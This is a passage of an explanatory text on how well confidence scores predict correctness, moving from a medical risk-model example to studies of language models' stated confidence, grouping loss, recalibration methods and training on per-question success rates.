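The accuracy of the forecast total loss also depends on the mix of people behind each score. Suppose another hospital uses the same classifier, and three quarters of its patients with a score of 0.6 belong to the low-risk group. Then only 40% of the patients with that score have cancer. At t = 0.5, the predicted loss from treating them is 0.20 per person, but the actual loss is 0.30, and treating none of them would give a lower loss. If everyone with a score of 0.6 had a true risk of 0.6, a change in the mix of patients could not cause this error.

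The English data contain a real case of this. The risk of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year, but the QRISK models did not include the calendar year. In pooled records from 1998 to 2015, leaving out the year adds to the spread, because patients from different years share a score. But everyone assessed in 2016 comes from the same lower-risk year, so their scores are too high on average. Pate and colleagues estimated that their fullest model, which included the year, would move about 3.8 million people in England, 57% of those above the statin threshold, to below it.

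## How much does a language model's confidence hide about single questions?

A language model can give a confidence, such as "70%", along with an answer. This number is a score like any other, with a label of 1 if the answer is correct. "The answer" can mean either a fresh answer, which the model would produce if asked again, or the fixed answer it has already given. Researchers can measure the conditional spread directly for fresh answers but not for fixed ones.

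### Fresh answers and fixed answers

A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call a confidence "capability-calibrated" if it matches the model's success rate on the question,

Q = P(a fresh answer is correct | question).

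This Q depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so further training can change it.

Yang and colleagues call the usual standard "response calibration". It concerns a fixed answer, so the answer is part of the input. If the question has a definite solution, Q is 0 or 1, and the spread at a calibrated confidence s is s(1 − s), as for any label that the input determines. Researchers can still study which kinds of answer are right more often than others with the same confidence.

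Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on a large set of questions. It answers half of them correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its average success rate is 70%, so the model is calibrated, but its confidence is off by 25 percentage points on every question. If the model samples a new answer each time, the variance of the success probability across questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. If we instead fix one sampled answer per question, each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance rises to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

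The spread in success rates matters when each question is attempted more than once. If every question had a success rate of 0.7, at least one of three attempts would be correct 97.3% of the time. In the example, the figure is almost 100% for the easy half and 83.4% for the hard half, or 91.7% overall. The calibrated confidence correctly predicts average accuracy with one attempt per question but overstates the benefit of trying again.

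### Asking again gives repeated labels

For a language model, a second independent label takes only some computing time. Two fresh answers per question are enough for the covariance estimator. In the example, both answers are correct for 55.25% of the questions, and subtracting 0.7² from 0.5525 gives the spread of 0.0625.

Each attempt has to start from the same prompt, with no earlier answers included. The answers are then independent for a given question, apart from any mistakes in grading. If the answer key is wrong, Q is the probability of matching the key, not of being right.

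Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three models, which gives each success rate a standard error of at most 0.05. They also asked the models, before answering, how likely they were to answer correctly. The table shows the average squared gap between this stated confidence and the success rate after isotonic recalibration, with its square root in brackets:

| Questions | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
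|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.184 (0.43) | 0.166 (0.41) | 0.081 (0.29) |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.014 (0.12) | 0.027 (0.16) | 0.022 (0.15) |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.050 (0.22) | 0.082 (0.29) | 0.022 (0.15) |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.154 (0.39) | 0.133 (0.36) | 0.055 (0.23) |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.120 (0.35) | 0.109 (0.33) | 0.075 (0.27) |
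| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.121 (0.35) | 0.135 (0.37) | 0.090 (0.30) |

Each figure is the sum of the average spread, any miscalibration left after recalibration, and a sampling error of at most 0.0025, so it is an approximate upper limit on the average spread. Such a limit can't be computed from single labels without further assumptions. On TriviaQA, a typical recalibrated confidence from Olmo differs from the success rate by about 43 percentage points. The figures for SimpleQA are small because the models rarely answer its questions correctly, so most success rates are close to zero and can't vary much. These small figures don't show that the models judge those questions well.

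The study's results also let us calculate the average label noise, E[Q(1 − Q)]. A confidence drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has an expected squared gap of 1/3 minus this noise. Yang and colleagues report 0.2745 for Olmo on TriviaQA, so the noise is 0.059. Adding Olmo's squared gap of 0.184 gives a Brier score of 0.243 for single answers, about three quarters of which comes from the gap between confidence and success rate. The same calculation gives Qwen a Brier score of 0.257 on GPQA, which is worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5. A calibrated forecast can't score above 0.25, so part of Qwen's gap must be miscalibration that the recalibration failed to remove.

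Some of the missing information is in the networks' internal activations. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple regression on these activations, to predict the success rate from the question. For Olmo on TriviaQA, the probe's squared gap was 0.110, compared with 0.184 for the recalibrated stated confidence. But for gpt-oss-20b, the stated confidence was usually more accurate than the probe.

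On many questions, a language model's success rate is close to 0 or 1. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) describes this pattern in tests with many attempts per problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B to build confidence targets for training. Of these targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model had solved many questions on every attempt or on none. A model with a success rate of 0.94 on a question would still solve it 50 times in a row about 5% of the time, so a target of 1 does not prove that the success rate is 1. But if most questions that receive a middling confidence have success rates near 0 or 1, the spread of those rates is close to its upper limit.

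### The first study of grouping loss in language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues were the first to study the grouping loss of generative models, in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They used facts from the YAGO knowledge base to write roughly 10,000 questions on each of three topics: people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music. They tested LLaMA, Mistral and Mixtral models, which are now several generations old.

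The study obtained a confidence for each answer in two ways. It asked the model for a probability, and it used SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the same question and measures how far they contradict the original. These extra answers affect only the confidence score. The label was whether the original answer was correct, so the study concerns fixed answers and could only estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. It estimated this bound with the region method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, using a decision tree to split the questions by the model's internal representation of them.

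For birth dates, Mistral-7B's calibration curve with SelfCheckGPT was close to the diagonal overall. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Chen and colleagues also found that answers tended to be more overconfident for people and organisations with fewer Wikipedia links to their pages, which they used as a measure of fame.

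Their correction method, reconfidencing, divides the questions into eight regions with a decision tree and fits a separate isotonic regression in each. The table gives three results for questions about composers. (Chen and colleagues add up the Brier score over both classes and multiply by 100, so the values here are their figures divided by 200.)

| Model and source of confidence | Brier score, ordinary recalibration | Brier score, reconfidencing | Grouping loss bound, ordinary recalibration | Grouping loss bound, reconfidencing |
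|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated | 0.171 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.170 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Reconfidencing had a better Brier score than ordinary recalibration in all 17 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.037. The Brier scores are better evidence that the method helps than the fall in the grouping loss bound, because the method corrects the same kind of regions that the bound measures. The method had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions, one of them medical.

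### Equal confidence, different accuracy

Newer models also show such differences. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used a predictor, already corrected for each topic, to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. On computer security questions where the predictor's confidence was 70–80%, it averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor looked calibrated. But only 50.0% of the answers were correct when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not.

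The published percentages imply groups of 34 and 53 answers. After correction for sampling noise, the difference between the groups gives a lower bound of about 0.037 on the spread, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the researchers chose this case as an illustration. For fixed answers, the total spread at this confidence is about 0.19, and this one feature of the reasoning accounts for about a fifth of it.

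Fedorova and colleagues had another language model answer yes-or-no questions about each reasoning text, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They then used the answers to define groups for multicalibration. The table gives Brier scores on new questions from four sets:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
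| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The correction in the top row matches scores to observed frequencies, so most of the further improvement probably comes from a smaller spread. Features of the reasoning helped more than topics on three of the four sets. The method requires labelled answers to the same kind of questions. It works even if the written reasoning does not reflect how the network reached its answer, as long as the reasoning helps to predict errors.

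Questions with similar confidence can also differ in accuracy because some are harder. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that when a question has more correct answers, accuracy rises but confidence falls. For a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, confidence was 0.154 lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one. Most methods ranked answers less accurately when the test mixed both kinds of question. The study measured ranking, not the spread of success rates at each confidence level, but its results imply that questions with equal confidence can have different success rates.

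### Confidence that hardly varies

Much of the work on language models measures only average calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a Brier score of 0.103, and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Random guessing with a matching confidence scores 0.1875. These scores do not show how much a model's chance of being right varies among questions where it states the same confidence.

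Stated confidence often takes only a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of a model's answers shared two or three confidence values, such as 95 and 100 on a scale of 0 to 100. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the highest confidence for about 92% of questions on average. The level sets, which group questions with the same stated confidence, are then large and can mix easy questions with hard ones. Average confidence across the small models still had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty, so it was somewhat informative.

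Sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree gives a more informative score. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly:

| Source of confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after recalibration | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
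| Probe of internal activations | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | – | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three because it stayed close to the average accuracy. But its resolution was about 0.032 lower than that of agreement. Since the labels and the ideal prediction are the same for both, its average spread was about 0.032 larger, though neither total is known.

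### Training on success rates

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Rewarding only correctness can make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), this kind of training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to more than 0.98.

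The group of answers also provides an estimate of Q for the question. Ma and colleagues have the model state its confidence after each answer and train that number towards a target of

λ × (share of the group that is correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is correct, otherwise 0).

With λ = 0.5 and six correct answers out of eight, the target confidence is 0.875 for the correct answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The confidence reward affects only the words that state the confidence, so it does not interfere with learning to answer correctly.

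On five sets of mathematics problems, this training lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as after training on correctness alone. Using only the group's success rate as the target gave an average ECE of 0.209, and using only each answer's correctness gave 0.138 with slightly lower accuracy. Training with the success rate alone did best on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.038, but gave an ECE of 0.433 on the much harder 2025 AIME problems.

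In theory, the reward has a weakness because it uses the absolute distance between the confidence and the target, so the best confidence is the median target instead of the mean. If a model has a success rate of 0.7 on a question and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best confidence with λ = 0.5 is 0.85. With squared distance, it would be 0.7.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses squared distance and separates the two events. Its models state one confidence before reasoning, with the group's success rate as the target, and another after answering, with the correctness of that answer as the target. On mathematics problems like those used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. Swapping the targets raised the ECE on all three other question sets, for both this model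 and a larger one.

The same study shows that a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. One comparison method trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state only a confidence before reasoning. The model's ECE was 0.023, but its AUC was 0.508, where chance is 0.5. It answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, so a constant forecast of 0.828 would have had a Brier score of 0.142, slightly better than the model's 0.143.

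To try to prevent this kind of collapse, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value before reinforcement learning. Like Ma and colleagues, they combine the success rate with the correctness of each answer. Adding this fine-tuning to Ma and colleagues' method lowered the average ECE on eight sets of mathematics problems from 0.122 to 0.104 and raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.76 but also raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.136. The low ECE without it was misleading because the confidence had clustered around the average accuracy.

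All three training studies report calibration and ranking but not the spread. Each samples several answers per question during evaluation, so they could use the product formula for pairs of labels to estimate the average squared gap between stated confidence and each question's success rate. The confidence would come from one attempt and the two labels from two other attempts.

### What one stated confidence tells a user

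Even if a model is calibrated on questions like the user's, 70% confidence doesn't mean it would answer the user's question correctly on 70% of attempts. The likely gap between confidence and success rate depends on the model and the kind of question. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the average squared gap was 0.019 even without recalibration, so at most about 21% of the questions can have a success rate 0.3 or more away from the stated confidence. For Olmo on TriviaQA, the average squared gap is too large to give any such limit.

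A model's stated confidence may also change if the user asks for it again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had models rate their confidence on the same question repeatedly. The standard deviation of the ratings for a question averaged 0.021 for a Claude model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 0.127 for a Claude model on GPQA.

Asking the question itself again in a new conversation is more useful. In the example with success rates of 95% and 45%, suppose two fresh answers agree. The shared answer must be correct if wrong answers never match, but if they always match, the probability that it is correct is 0.5525/0.705 = 78%, only slightly above the original 70%. Agreement is least informative when a model makes the same mistake every time. The user then has to check the answer, for example against a reliable source.
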